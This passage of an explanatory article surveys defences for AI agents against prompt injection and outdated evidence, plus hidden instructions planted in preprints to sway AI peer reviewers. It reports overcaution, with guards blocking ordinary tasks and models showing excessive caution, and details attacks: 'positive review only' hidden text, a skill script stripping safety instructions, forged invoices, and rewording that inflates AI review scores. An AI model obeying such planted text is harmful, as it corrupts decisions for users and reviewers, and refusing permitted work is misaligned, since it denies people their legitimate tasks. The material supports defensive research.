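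AIRGuard's advantage is clearer on ordinary tasks. On DTAP-150 with Haiku, the agent completed 76.0% of them with AIRGuard, 52.0% with ARGUS and 42.0% with MELON. It completed 94.0% without a defence, so AIRGuard still prevented it from finishing about a fifth of the tasks it could otherwise do.

The developers also tested putting the same rules only in the agent's prompt. With GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, this reduced successful attacks from 22% to 17% and left completed tasks at 86%. The full guard reduced successful attacks to 4% and completed tasks to 75%. Enforcing the rules outside the model therefore provided most of the protection and caused the drop in completed tasks.

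Eight AgentTrap attacks succeeded against AIRGuard with GPT-5.4-mini and nine with GPT-5.3-Codex. In five of the eight and six of the nine, the guard did not detect that the decisive action would enable an attack. The developers describe such actions as apparently compatible with the task, which suggests that the agent's authority was too broad to exclude them, so whether to allow them depended on the risk estimate.

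Two cases show how coarse that authority could be. In one, a skill contained a script that would have removed safety instructions from a project file. AIRGuard blocked the script because the agent had permission to read, write and respond but not to run programs. In the other, AIRGuard stopped a script from adding a hidden note to a presentation, but the agent then reported that it could not complete the task.

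In a third case, the attack was meant to make the agent present an authoritative ranking of suppliers based on low-trust documents. AIRGuard blocked access to one file and allowed seven others, and the agent never produced the ranking. This counts as a successful defence, but the rule about side effects contributed little to it. A ranking is only text, so the rule would not have prevented the agent from misleading the user if it had read the blocked file.

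All the tests ran in isolated environments with simulated services, so they do not show how AIRGuard performs in a company. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

### Influence, task authority and blocked work

AIRGuard observes an agent's calls from outside the model, so it has to infer which resource influenced each one. FIDES instead assumes that everything in the prompt had an influence. If AIRGuard misses the forged invoice's influence, a precise authority record will still block the forged account. Such a mistake is more dangerous when the record is broad, as in the case of the other registered supplier.

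The guard must also be able to intercept the call. According to its paper, AIRGuard cannot enforce its rules in software that hides side effects inside tool servers or runs generated code outside the guard. An organisation would have to change such software before using AIRGuard with it.

A clerk who writes "pay the latest invoice" does not specify a scope, a lifetime or a list of capabilities. A person or program has to work these out from the request and the company's policy. If the resulting limits are too broad, AIRGuard will still enforce them as written, and its developers aim to narrow task authority in future work. *Agenra* (2026), which proposes a language for such rules, leaves this work to the organisation that builds the application, which must describe the effects of each tool, classify the sources and control who issues approvals. The monitor cannot enforce a requirement that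 is missing from the policy, so it would not apply the company's 20,000-euro ceiling if the company forgot to include it.

Limits that are too narrow cause the opposite problem. A language model that reviewed the DTAP-150 results found clearly excessive caution in 18% of ordinary tasks when AIRGuard ran with either Claude model, but in only 6% to 8% with the two OpenAI models.

More capable models don't necessarily solve this. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested a different defence, Policy-Guard, with six assistants. During ordinary tasks, Policy-Guard blocked 18.4% to 38.3% of the calls that would have changed something. The success rate on these tasks fell from 92.6% to 84.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 94.0% to 83.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, both of which now have successors. A more permissive guard, Tool-Guard, blocked at most 5.9% of such calls during ordinary tasks, but it also blocked fewer calls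 during attacks.

### SARA: a suggestion does not become permission by repetition

SARA, from researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, followed in August 2026. It first turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted effects, operations and scope, along with any values the user stated. It treats everything tools return as untrusted, which would include the supplier register in the invoice case.

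A separate model, the probe, then examines each tool result without considering the user's goal. It looks for text that proposes an action the agent's tools could carry out, whether or not the text is malicious. An email address in a contact list does not count, but if a document contains a request for the agent to forward a report to that address, SARA records the proposed tool, the argument and the address.

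Once the probe has found such a proposal, SARA fully reviews every later call with a real side effect. Most reads and queries can run without this review, but SARA marks their results "data only". Data-only results can supply a file identifier for a task the user has authorised, but they cannot by themselves establish a new recipient, permission or amount. Results marked "goal-bound" keep their recorded link to the authorised task and can support later calls more strongly.

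A call c that goes through full review must satisfy three conditions:

Auth(c) = G(c) ∧ C(c) ∧ A(c)

G requires the call to stay within the user's goal. C requires earlier successful calls to have established everything the call depends on, and A requires every argument to have an acceptable basis.

SARA adds a rule called No-History-Promotion for values that first appeared in a proposed action. Suppose an email tells the agent to pay a certain account, and the agent looks up the account before paying. The account number then appears in the result of a successful call, but SARA does not count this repetition as support for the payment. Support for the number must come from the user's request or the contract.

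This could also cause problems with a genuine invoice. Invoices usually include a request to pay a particular account, so the probe would probably record the account number as part of a proposed action. If the register then returned the same number, the match alone would not authorise the payment under No-History-Promotion. The contract would have to make clear that the clerk wants to pay the account in the register. Kairos, by contrast, accepts a value if it matches one from a trusted source, but someone has to decide which sources to trust.

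The SARA paper compares SARA with nine other defences on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDyn contains shopping, programming and everyday tasks in which the next step often depends on what the agent finds. The table shows some AgentDyn results for two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

| Defence | Successful attacks, GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary tasks completed, GPT-4o-mini | Successful attacks, Gemini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini |
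|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 65.0% | 30.9% | 79.0% |
| AIRGuard | 13.6% | 54.9% | 25.6% | 67.9% |
| CaMeL | 0.1% | 25.3% | 0.2% | 49.4% |
| SARA | 0.2% | 56.0% | 0.6% | 67.1% |

SARA stopped almost as many attacks as CaMeL and completed far more ordinary tasks. AIRGuard did much worse than in its own developers' tests. Across both benchmarks and models, 13.3% to 27.0% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 15.8% to 33.3% without a defence. A competing team ran the retest on weaker models, so it does not disprove the earlier results, but it gives reason to doubt that they would carry over to other tasks and models.

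The developers also removed parts of SARA one at a time, using GPT-4o-mini. On AgentDyn, removing the check on arguments raised the attack success rate from 0.2% to 2.7%. Removing the record of earlier successful calls did not let more attacks through, but the share of tasks completed fell from 56.0% to 49.2%, because the agent needed that record to justify identifiers it had found during the task. Removing No-History-Promotion raised the attack success rate to 0.75%.

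*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* reports no tests outside these benchmarks. SARA used about twice as much input text as an undefended agent, and its decisions depend on models that can misjudge a call. SARA does not cover cases where users tell the agent to follow whatever a document says, or where false data only changes a value within the permitted scope.

### SAGE-Fin: checking permission again before the action

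A lifetime in an authority record helps only if the guard checks it when the action takes effect. An agent might obtain approval, wait an hour and act after the approver has withdrawn it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested 28 attempts to change data after a pause for approval, when the permission was no longer valid. All 28 changes went through without protection, but a program that rechecked the permission blocked them all.

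Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated which checks such a system needs in *From Evidence to Effect*. They ran 120 scripted cases without a language model and found no unauthorised effects when every check was active. When they stopped marking approvals as used, reused approvals caused 12 unauthorised effects. Another six occurred when the system could not distinguish continuous permission from permission that someone had withdrawn and later restored.

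SAGE-Fin, developed by Tang, Liu and colleagues and published in August 2026, applies similar checks to agents in financial markets. Their paper, *Context Is Not Authority* (2026), describes a customer service agent that quoted a standard fee to a customer whose account had a different rate. The fee schedule was a genuine source, but the agent had no current evidence about the customer's account, so it should have asked for clarification or given only general information.

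SAGE-Fin records completed work and permissions as receipts. Some receipts only document progress, such as a reserved budget or a passed test. Separate types of receipt permit the system to send a response, execute a trade or put a policy into force. Each permission covers one exact response, order or policy and has a stated scope and expiry time. In the invoice case, a record that the finance department had set aside 8,400 euros would not permit the payment.

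Before acting, SAGE-Fin examines the request again using current information. Required evidence that is missing or out of date counts as "coverage debt", which lowers the limit on what the agent may do or blocks the action. For a given type of action, the limit is

A = A_base ∧ A_coverage ∧ A_state ∧ A_market,

where ∧ selects the most restrictive limit. A strong market signal therefore cannot make up for a missing check, just as a low risk estimate in AIRGuard cannot make up for missing authority. If the supplier register marked the supplier as blocked after the manager's approval, the same approach would stop the payment.

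However, the prototype does not record which receipts have been used. It rejects a receipt issued for a different action, but may accept the same receipt twice for the same action. A payment system with this gap could pay the invoice twice.

Tang and colleagues tested SAGE-Fin on 616 cases, and the prototype made the expected decision in all of them. The researchers wrote the rules, cases and expected decisions themselves, and the tests involved no language model. The result shows that the prototype follows its rules, but not that the rules are right. A version that checked permissions only when it issued them approved 61 of the 587 requests that the full rules reject, which supports checking permissions again before use.

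SAGE-Fin is the only one of the three systems with reported use in production. Its component for checking responses to customers handled real requests at an unnamed digital-asset platform, and a team separate from the developers judged it very useful. But the platform released no figures on how many unauthorised responses SAGE-Fin stopped or how many legitimate ones it blocked. The checks on trades, which are more like invoice payments than customer responses are, exist only as a prototype.

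## AI paper review: a source that must be read but cannot be trusted

In peer review, researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. If a language model writes the review, the paper has to influence the verdict, because it contains most of the evidence. But the paper's authors want a good verdict, and they chose its wording. A reviewer has no register of how good papers are, whereas an invoice agent can ignore the account number on an invoice and use the one in the supplier register.

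AI already writes many reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined all 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. A detection tool had classified 21% of them as AI-generated.

### Hidden instructions in preprints

In July 2025, journalists found that some researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) identified 17 such papers on arXiv, a public site for preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed). The lead authors worked mostly in computer science, at 14 institutions in eight countries. They put the instructions in white or tiny type so that people would overlook them but a model would read them. The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* describes one paper with the hidden text directly below the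 abstract.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, reports that he searched arXiv on 7 July and found 18 papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers. The instructions were only to give a favourable review in ten papers, to recommend acceptance in three, and to do both in two. The other three papers contained an outline for the whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites. He considers 18 a minimum, because authors can hide instructions in the version they submit to a conference and remove them before making the paper public.

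One author withdrew his paper, according to *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article in Cursor, a Dutch university's news site. Another defended the hidden text as a measure against "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Lin rejects this defence because a genuine trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, whereas the hidden text in all 18 papers asked for something that favoured the author. A trap could, for instance, ask for a review of a different paper. He calls the practice a "questionable research practice", a category below the most serious misconduct. He thinks authors probably copied the text from one another, because the wording is nearly identical.

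Hidden instructions do not always work. In Lin's own test with Google's Gemini, they made no difference when the user explicitly asked for critical comments. But he also cites a 2024 study by Ye and colleagues in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. Newer models have replaced those available then, but *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, reports that some models are still highly vulnerable while others are much more resistant.

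### Conference rules in 2026

Most conferences forbid hidden instructions and reject papers without review if they contain any, according to Baumann and colleagues. Conferences agree much less on whether reviewers may use AI. The table lists some of the rules and trials for 2026 described by Baumann and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues.

| Conference | Rule or trial |
|---|---|
| AAAI | Every paper that enters full review gets a labelled AI review in addition to human ones. The AI review contains no score or recommendation. |
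| AISTATS | Reviewers may not use language models. Hidden instructions that favour the author count as misconduct. |
| COLM | Authors and reviewers must disclose substantial help from AI. |
| EMNLP | In a trial, authors see an AI review only after they have replied to the human ones. It plays no part in the decision. |
| ICLR | Reviewers may use language models to write reviews. |
| ICML | Authors choose whether reviewers may use language models to understand the paper and polish the review, or not at all. |
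| NeurIPS | In a trial, the conference randomly assigns reviewers to work without AI, with free use of a model or with structured help from one. |

To enforce its rule, ICML put its own hidden text in the papers it sent to reviewers, and staff checked any review that showed signs of it. ICML flagged about 1% of reviews as violating the ban on AI that those reviewers had accepted. As a result, it rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions.

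Rao and colleagues had tested a similar technique, in which hidden text makes a model include a rare phrase or citation in its review. According to Wang and colleagues, the planted citations appeared in 98.6% of the AI-written reviews in the test. The technique is an indirect prompt injection used for enforcement, and it works only because models still follow hidden instructions.

### Judgement integrity

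A conference can remove hidden instructions because they serve no legitimate purpose in a paper. Lin suggests detecting them by comparing the text stored in the file with the text that software recognises in an image of the page, since hidden text appears only in the stored version. This test does not catch favourable wording, because that wording is visible on the page.

Qu and colleagues define a property, judgement integrity, that covers both problems. An agent has it if its decisions depend only on the task-relevant content of untrusted data. They write q for the user's request, d for the untrusted data and J(q, d) for the agent's decision. They then consider an addition δ that is irrelevant to the task, meaning that it would not change the answer of a correct reasoner. Judgement integrity requires that, for every such δ,

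J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d),

where d ⊕ δ is the data with the addition. For example, a sentence claiming that leading experts admire the paper does not change its results, so it should not change the score. The sentence contains no instruction, and the model does not have to mistake it for one. It only has to give it too much weight.

The definition assumes that a correct answer exists, but Baumann and colleagues point out that there is no agreed measure of a paper's true quality. Researchers therefore keep the methods and results fixed, reword the paper and see whether its score changes. Even then, a higher score does not prove manipulation, because clearer writing can help a reviewer recognise a real contribution.

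Satisfying the equation is also not enough to make a reviewer good, since a model that gave every paper five out of ten would satisfy it perfectly. The score should also change when the evidence does. Wang and colleagues describe a test of this by Dycke and Gurevych, who made 931 altered versions of 133 accepted papers. The change broke a link on which the paper's argument depended in 391 versions and left the argument intact in the other 540. The automated reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two groups.

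Shopping agents face a similar problem, since they have to read product descriptions and reviews that sellers can influence. Qu and colleagues give the example of an agent that misjudges a product's quality because of planted reviews, though they did not test this. Louck and colleagues tested a closely related case, in which a publisher's false claim about a competitor swayed agents choosing a software package. The claim counts as task-irrelevant under the definition, because it doesn't change which package is better. But an agent that reads only the catalogue cannot know this, so careful reasoning would not protect it without another source.

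### How much wording can change a score

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, tested favourable wording on more than 500 recent preprints in machine learning, computer vision and language processing. They divided each paper into three parts according to how much an AI editor could change. The editor could rewrite the introduction, discussion and similar sections freely, as long as it added no unsupported scientific claims. It could rephrase the methods but had to preserve the facts. It could not change the data, tables, figures, equations, proofs or numerical results.

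The editor received several AI reviews of the paper, revised the wording in response and submitted the new version for another set of reviews. It repeated this for up to eight rounds, keeping a new version only if its reviews were more favourable. The reviewers worked from ICLR's full official guidelines. In each case, the editor used the same model as the reviewer.

| Reviewer model | Average score before | Average score after | Papers that gained at least one point |
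|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |

The average gain across the three models was 1.21 points out of ten. Changing how a paper presented its importance and its relation to earlier research helped more than polishing sentences. Getting the reviewer to list more strengths was easier than getting it to drop a criticism. In 31.6% of rounds, the criticism became harsher.

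One paper, which had tested its idea on only two datasets, went from a score of 3 to 6 after a rewrite that left the experiments unchanged. The first review criticised the small number of datasets. The review of the rewritten version listed the same two datasets as a strength, repeating the paper's new description of them. Three of the six original criticisms disappeared and the other three became milder.

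General revision appears to explain part of the effect, although Yang and colleagues conclude that ordinary polishing does not explain it. In their comparison on a smaller set of papers, an agent that revised the whole text without trying to manipulate the reviewer gained 0.90 points with Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 1.53 for the full method. Some of the gain may also be due to chance, because the method keeps the best of several versions, although averaging several reviews reduces this problem.

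Baumann and colleagues used a much simpler method. They gave a model the paper and one AI review, and had it rewrite the paper once, for about 25 US cents. They did this for 60 ICLR papers with four prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Nobody checked the rewrites, and some added interpretations that the experiments did not support, so this result isolates wording less strictly than Yang and colleagues' test does.

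All the models in these two experiments have successors, which may be harder or easier to influence. But a single rewrite requires no technical skill and breaks no current conference rule, so authors have little reason not to try it. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) warns of a growing gap between a paper's quality and its score if automated writing adapts to automated reviewing.

### Why authorisation does not prevent this

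Suppose a conference builds its review agent on CaMeL, which fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. In simplified notation, the program could be:

```
paper = read_submission("Paper 12")
score = ask_quarantined_model("Rate this paper from 1 to 10", paper)
record_score(paper = "Paper 12", score = score)
```

A hidden instruction could not make this program open another submission or email a confidential review to an outsider. But the quarantined model has to read the paper, and its score is a valid number whether the model based it on the experiments or on flattering language. The conference could forbid scores that come from an untrusted source, but then the agent could not score any paper.

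FIDES, which restricts actions according to labels on data, has the same difficulty. It would label the score untrusted because the score depends on the paper, and a rewrite would not change that label. The label records that the paper influenced the score, but not whether the model weighed each part correctly. A permission record like AIRGuard's could authorise the agent to record one score for this paper, but both a 3 and a 6 would be within its scope.

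These systems control which sources may influence a decision. In paper review, the source is approved and the action is authorised, but the model errs in how it weighs what it reads. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges this limit in his own system, noting that a diagnosis or code can be wrong even when every value in the action has valid authority.

Qu and colleagues assessed eleven defences without running them. They credit CaMeL with full protection against planted instructions and improper data flows, but give neither CaMeL nor Progent any credit for protecting against skewed judgement. Five other defences get partial credit for this, largely because they try to detect or remove planted text, but none guarantees protection.

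### Partial remedies

A conference could limit the influence of a paper's wording by splitting the review between two models. The first would extract fixed facts from the paper, such as how many datasets the researchers used and which methods they compared. The second would judge the paper from this record, without reading the paper itself. Describing the datasets favourably would not change the number recorded.

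Santos-Grueiro's system includes a mechanism of this kind, which checks a narrow value and releases it to one designated field. He tested whether it kept attackers from gaining authority, but not whether it made judgements more accurate. The method is also better suited to values that a model can extract fairly mechanically, such as a sample size or a price. To fill in a field for whether the idea is original, the model has to make the same judgement from the same flattering text.

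Set criteria help only to a limited extent. Wang and colleagues report that official conference guidelines can bring AI scores closer to human averages, while rigid systems that add up points give less consistent results. But the reviewers in Yang and colleagues' experiment had ICLR's complete guidelines and still gave higher scores to reworded papers. A model given criteria still judges whether a paper meets them using text the author wrote.

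Checking the paper against other evidence has more support. A reviewer can compare a claim of originality with earlier publications, or a reported result with the code that produced it. In an experiment by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, which Wang and colleagues describe, auditors who looked for errors were right 55% of the time with the paper alone. Adding code, logs and records of the program runs raised this to 82%. The paper's authors supply this material, so it is not fully independent, but rewriting an introduction does not change it.

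A second AI reviewer is a weaker check. Baumann and colleagues found that different AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and at 0.15 with human scores. Yang and colleagues report that wording optimised for one model remained effective on another. If two models respond to the same flattering language, their agreement adds little evidence that the paper is good.

The conference can also leave the verdict to people. AAAI did this in 2026, when it produced AI reviews without scores for 22,977 papers. At ICLR 2025, an AI system suggested improvements to reviews that people had written, but it did not change scores or take part in decisions about acceptance. Reviewers revised 5,031 of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions, and other readers judged the revised reviews clearer and more informative.

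As the Amazon case showed, though, AI output is advisory only if people check it independently. Russo Latona and colleagues estimate that reviewers had AI help with at least 15.8% of the reviews at ICLR 2024. Papers with such a review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher than similar papers without one, and the difference was 4.9 points for borderline papers. They inferred the use of AI from the text, and the comparison cannot prove that AI caused the difference. But the AI-assisted reviews were slightly more lenient than other reviews of the same papers, even though a person had submitted each one. A conference could require reviewers to record their own score before seeing any AI assessment, which would at least show how often the AI changes their minds.

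## Outdated evidence: testing whether information still holds when the agent acts

Labels, permission records and fixed plans all let outdated information through if it comes from an approved source, such as Amazon's internal wiki. To catch it, an agent's operators have to check whether the information is still true when the agent uses it.

### When a source was written, verified and in force

Three dates bear on currency, and people often confuse them:

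- **Date of writing:** when the author recorded the information.
- **Date of last verification:** when someone last compared the information with the facts and found it correct.
- **Validity boundary:** the date on which the information stops applying.

In the invoice example, suppose the finance department wrote the earlier payment policy, with its approval limit of 10,000 euros, in March 2024 and confirmed it in November 2025. The policy applied until 31 December 2025, when the present limit of 5,000 euros replaced it. In January 2026, the agent finds the old policy and sees that someone verified it only two months ago. If it relied on that verification, it would release 8,400 euros without asking a manager. Of the three dates, only the validity boundary, 31 December 2025, shows that the policy no longer applies.

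A document's age does not reliably show whether its contents apply when the agent acts. A policy from 2015 may still be in force, while one published yesterday may not take effect until next month.

### Outdated documents that overturn correct answers

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested what happens when a model knows the current answer but receives an outdated document. The study collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed, in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which courts deferred to federal agencies.

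The researchers first asked each model a question without any document. If it answered correctly, they asked again and added a short statement of the old guidance. They counted the second answer as "poisoned" if it was wrong. No attacker was involved, and the old guidance was genuine.

In tests of five models, all of which now have successors, one outdated statement overturned many correct answers. For the four Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, it overturned 66% to 91% of correct answers in medicine, 20% to 62% in law, 17% to 35% in software and 41% to 54% in platform policy. The larger models were not consistently more resistant. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in each area correctly on its own, but an outdated statement overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine and 16 of 79 in the other three areas combined.

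The rates for Qwen and Llama partly measure how closely the models follow instructions, because the prompt called the old guidance the "most current" documentation and told the model to follow it over its own knowledge. A company might well give its assistant a similar instruction, because it wants answers based on its own documents. With a neutral heading and no such instruction, the outdated statement still overturned 30% of the correct medical answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 37% of those from Qwen2.5-7B.

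Telling the model to trust its own knowledge instead would cause other errors. GPT-4o correctly answered every question about long-settled medical changes but only 76% of those about recent ones. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 100% to 87%. The recent questions may also have been harder, but models need documents to learn what has changed since their training. When Ahmed and colleagues gave six Qwen and Llama models the current guidance, the models corrected 97% to 100% of the errors they had made without it.

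### What a validity boundary adds to a date

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the document the same and varied only the stated date of the user's question. They used 50 changes in guidance, each with a clear date when the old guidance stopped applying. The model should have followed the old guidance for questions dated before that point and given the new answer for questions dated after it.

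With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B made the switch in 6 of the 50 pairs and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. The researchers then told the models when the old guidance stopped applying. Qwen made all 50 switches, whether this information appeared in a sentence or in a small table. Llama made 47 with the sentence and all 50 with the table. The smaller versions of both models improved much less.

The models did poorly with dates alone partly because the year in which a guideline was written does not show when it was replaced, so a model has to know that already. With an explicit boundary, it only has to compare two dates. The researchers' study of the models' internal workings supports this explanation, since the components that processed the boundary also helped with ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers. Software can compare two dates without a language model, provided someone has recorded the boundary.

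Models may also fail to act on what they recognise. When asked in a separate prompt, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded. But when the prompt told it to follow the document, it abandoned a correct answer in 35 of 53 cases. It also labelled 39 of the 87 current recommendations as superseded, so its labels were unreliable.

Search software can favour recent documents to reduce the chance that the model sees outdated ones. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking that gave equal weight to relevance and recency, with a small bonus for documents that mention replacing earlier guidance. When the dates were correct, it reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o. Without dates it made little difference, and with wrong dates it never selected the current document.

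### Memories that no longer hold

Agents also keep notes from earlier sessions, and these can become outdated without anyone correcting them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, asks how to recover from a broken leg. The second message does not mention cycling, but the assistant should no longer plan a commute by bicycle.

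The researchers built 400 such scenarios and tested each in three ways. They asked directly whether the old information still held, made a request that wrongly assumed it did, and set a task that depended on the new situation. The later message concerned the same fact in half of the scenarios, such as a new lease in another city, and affected the old fact indirectly in the rest, as the broken leg does.

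The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 55.2% of the tests, and GPT-5.4 passed 15.7%. Both now have successors. The table compares Gemini with CUPMEM, the researchers' prototype, which runs on the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

| Test | Gemini, same fact | Gemini, indirect effect | CUPMEM, same fact | CUPMEM, indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question about the old information | 92.0% | 69.0% | 91.0% | 89.0% |
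| Request that assumes the old information | 30.0% | 14.0% | 78.0% | 75.0% |
| Task that depends on the new situation | 71.0% | 55.0% | 32.0% | 43.0% |

Gemini usually identified the change when asked about it, but complied with most requests that assumed the old situation still held. For example, a clerk who writes "pay the supplier at the usual account" assumes that the account hasn't changed.

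CUPMEM checks old memories when new information arrives rather than when the user asks a question. It marks each affected memory as still valid, outdated, replaced or uncertain, and blocks requests that rely on an outdated one. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, although CUPMEM did worse than Gemini on practical tasks.

Some scenarios have no certain answer. In one, a user who lived in Portland finds a scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, and the assistant is supposed to conclude that the user has moved, but the user could be on holiday. An agent that isn't sure should ask, particularly before it does something it can't undo.

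### Old and new versions side by side

When someone states the new fact outright, an agent's memory may contain both the old and new versions. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. With the current fact and three unrelated statements, Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the old version of the fact, it answered 44.6% correctly. The newer Qwen3-14B fell from 100% to 87.8%.

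In every added error, the model repeated the old version. But the updates were invented, such as a new author for *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the old versions often matched what the models had learned in training. The models may therefore have chosen the old versions because they were familiar, rather than because they were outdated.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used real changes, such as a cyclist joining a new team, and measured both what the search software found and what a model then answered. Ordinary search by similarity ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the 468 test questions, because the old and new versions match the question roughly equally well. An obvious fix is to take the two best matches and put the more recent one first. The table compares this fix with a memory that overwrites the old version whenever it detects a new one.

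| Method | Current version ranked first | Correct answers, Qwen2.5-14B | Correct answers, GLM-4.6 | Correct answers with years shown, Qwen2.5-14B | Correct answers with years shown, GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 46.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| More recent match first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Old version overwritten | 97.2% | 97.9% | 97.4% | 97.9% | 97.0% |

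The repair, which put the recent version first, doubled the search score but made Qwen2.5-14B's answers much worse. A team that measured only the search results would have judged it a success. The old version was still in the prompt, below the recent one. When Murshed reversed the order of the same statements, the repair improved Qwen's answers, so they depended heavily on position.

To confirm that the leftover versions caused the harm, he compared two methods that ranked the same statement first for every question. One kept the old versions further down the list and the other removed them. Qwen answered 32.7% of questions correctly with the old versions present and 98.3% without them. For GLM-4.6, the figures were 68.4% and 97.9%.

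Showing the year of each statement almost closed the gap in Murshed's experiment, but dates barely helped in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment. This is probably because Murshed's models could see both versions and pick the later one, while Ahmed's had a single old document and nothing to compare it with. Dates therefore help an agent choose between two versions, but they cannot reveal that a newer version exists elsewhere.

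### Removing superseded facts

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes MemStrata, a filter that keeps superseded facts from reaching the model. It splits a statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "session timeout", "is" and "1800 seconds". If a new statement has the same subject and relation but a different value, the filter records an end date for the old one and stops retrieving it. The old statement stays in the records, so staff can still check what the agent would have relied on last month.

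The filter uses a fixed rule because similarity cannot identify a contradiction. In a set of 98 labelled pairs, contradictory statements were on average slightly more similar to the original than rephrased duplicates were. Changing a number from 1800 to 3600, for example, alters the text less than rewording the sentence does.

Yadav tested the filter with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, on four sets of 20 to 30 changed facts about software. When the model had to answer, it gave the outdated value in 15% to 40% of cases with ordinary retrieval. With MemStrata, it did so in 3.3% of cases in one set and never in the other three.

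Yadav works for the company that makes MemStrata. The test statements followed simple templates with one value each, and the software could extract a usable subject, relation and value from about 97% of changes. On more natural text, that share fell to about 44%. Murshed found a similar weakness in a method that recognised facts by a person's full name. It ranked the current version first for 97.2% of questions, but for only 16.9% when later statements used short forms such as a surname.

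A memory system can also correctly record that a fact has changed and still return the old version. Graphiti, one of the systems Murshed tested, marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as invalid, but its default search returned them anyway. When he made the search use these marks, the share of questions for which it ranked the current version first rose from 34.7% to 83.3%. ERASE, a method that edits old memories, deleted too much when Qwen2.5-14B controlled it. It removed facts about people the new statement did not mention, and for 13.3% of the facts tested, no version appeared in the results.

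MemStrata's rule treats statements that arrive later as newer and does not consider who made them. If the invoice agent stored account numbers this way, the number on a forged invoice would replace the genuine one if it arrived later. An old policy could also replace the current one if a copy of it arrived late. The company should therefore let a new statement replace an old one only if its source has authority over that fact, as the supplier register has over account numbers.

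### The freshness ceiling

Information that is current when an agent decides can be outdated by the time it acts. In *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026) calculate how much this delay reduces certainty.

Suppose a fact changes at a constant average rate λ. Divide the time τ since its last verification into n short intervals. The chance of a change in one interval is about λτ/n, so the chance that the fact survives all of them is (1 − λτ/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

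P(the fact still holds) = e^(−λτ).

Let t_v be the time of the last verification, t_d the time of the decision and t_a the time of the action. The age of the evidence at the time of action has two parts:

t_a − t_v = (t_d − t_v) + (t_a − t_d).

The probability therefore splits into two factors:

P = e^(−λ(t_d − t_v)) × e^(−λ(t_a − t_d)).

Better search and more frequent updates can improve only the first factor, which reaches its maximum of 1 if someone verifies the fact at the moment of decision. Even then, the probability cannot exceed the second factor, e^(−λ(t_a − t_d)), a limit called the freshness ceiling.

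If a fact changes every 30 days on average, λ = 1/30 per day. Suppose someone verifies it on Monday, the agent decides on Tuesday, and the company acts on Friday. By then the evidence is four days old, and the fact still holds with probability e^(−4/30) ≈ 0.875. Verifying it on Tuesday instead would raise the probability only to e^(−3/30) ≈ 0.905, the highest possible for a check made no later than the decision.

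Most decisions depend on several facts. If five independent facts of this kind must all hold on Friday, the probability that they do is e^(−5 × 4/30) ≈ 0.51. Verifying all five an hour before acting would raise it to about 0.99.

The formula is a rough guide. Facts often change in bursts, for instance when a company revises all its policies at the start of a year. They also often change together, which makes the chance that all five hold higher than 0.51.

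### The decision ledger

An agent can't always wait until the last moment to decide, so it needs a way to learn of changes between deciding and acting. Merimi and colleagues propose a decision ledger, a record of every decision the agent has made but not yet carried out. Each entry contains the choice and its alternatives, the evidence, the time of action, the deadline for changing the decision, and background facts about what the choice depends on.

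In one example, an assistant picks a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the electricity company announces that a substation will shut down from 19:50. The substation supplies the restaurant and its district, but the announcement mentions neither, so a search for news about the restaurant would miss it.

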